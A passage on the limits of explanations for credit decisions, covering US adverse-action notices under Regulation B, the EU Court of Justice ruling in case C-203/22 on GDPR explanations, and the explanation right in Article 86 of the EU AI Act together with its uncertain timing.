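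These notices can fall well short of recourse. Barocas and colleagues explain that lenders usually give no more than four reasons, and that the official interpretation of Regulation B lets them cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. One method the interpretation suggests is to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, which may have little to do with the smallest change that would get the applicant accepted. In the running example, a bank could write "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" without mentioning the raise of 1. The regulation's sample form also lists "unable to verify income", so a lender that could not confirm an applicant's figures can refuse her and give that as the reason.

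The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the company did not necessarily have to disclose its algorithm.

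The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not require that the person be able to make the change. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. A company therefore cannot refuse simply by citing secrecy or the risk of gaming.

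Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions made using high-risk AI systems. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank may therefore have to explain the role of its credit model but not, under this article, the role of the software that flagged an application as fake.

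Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter but relies on that classification, so a postponement would leave it unclear whether applicants could use the right it grants in the meantime.
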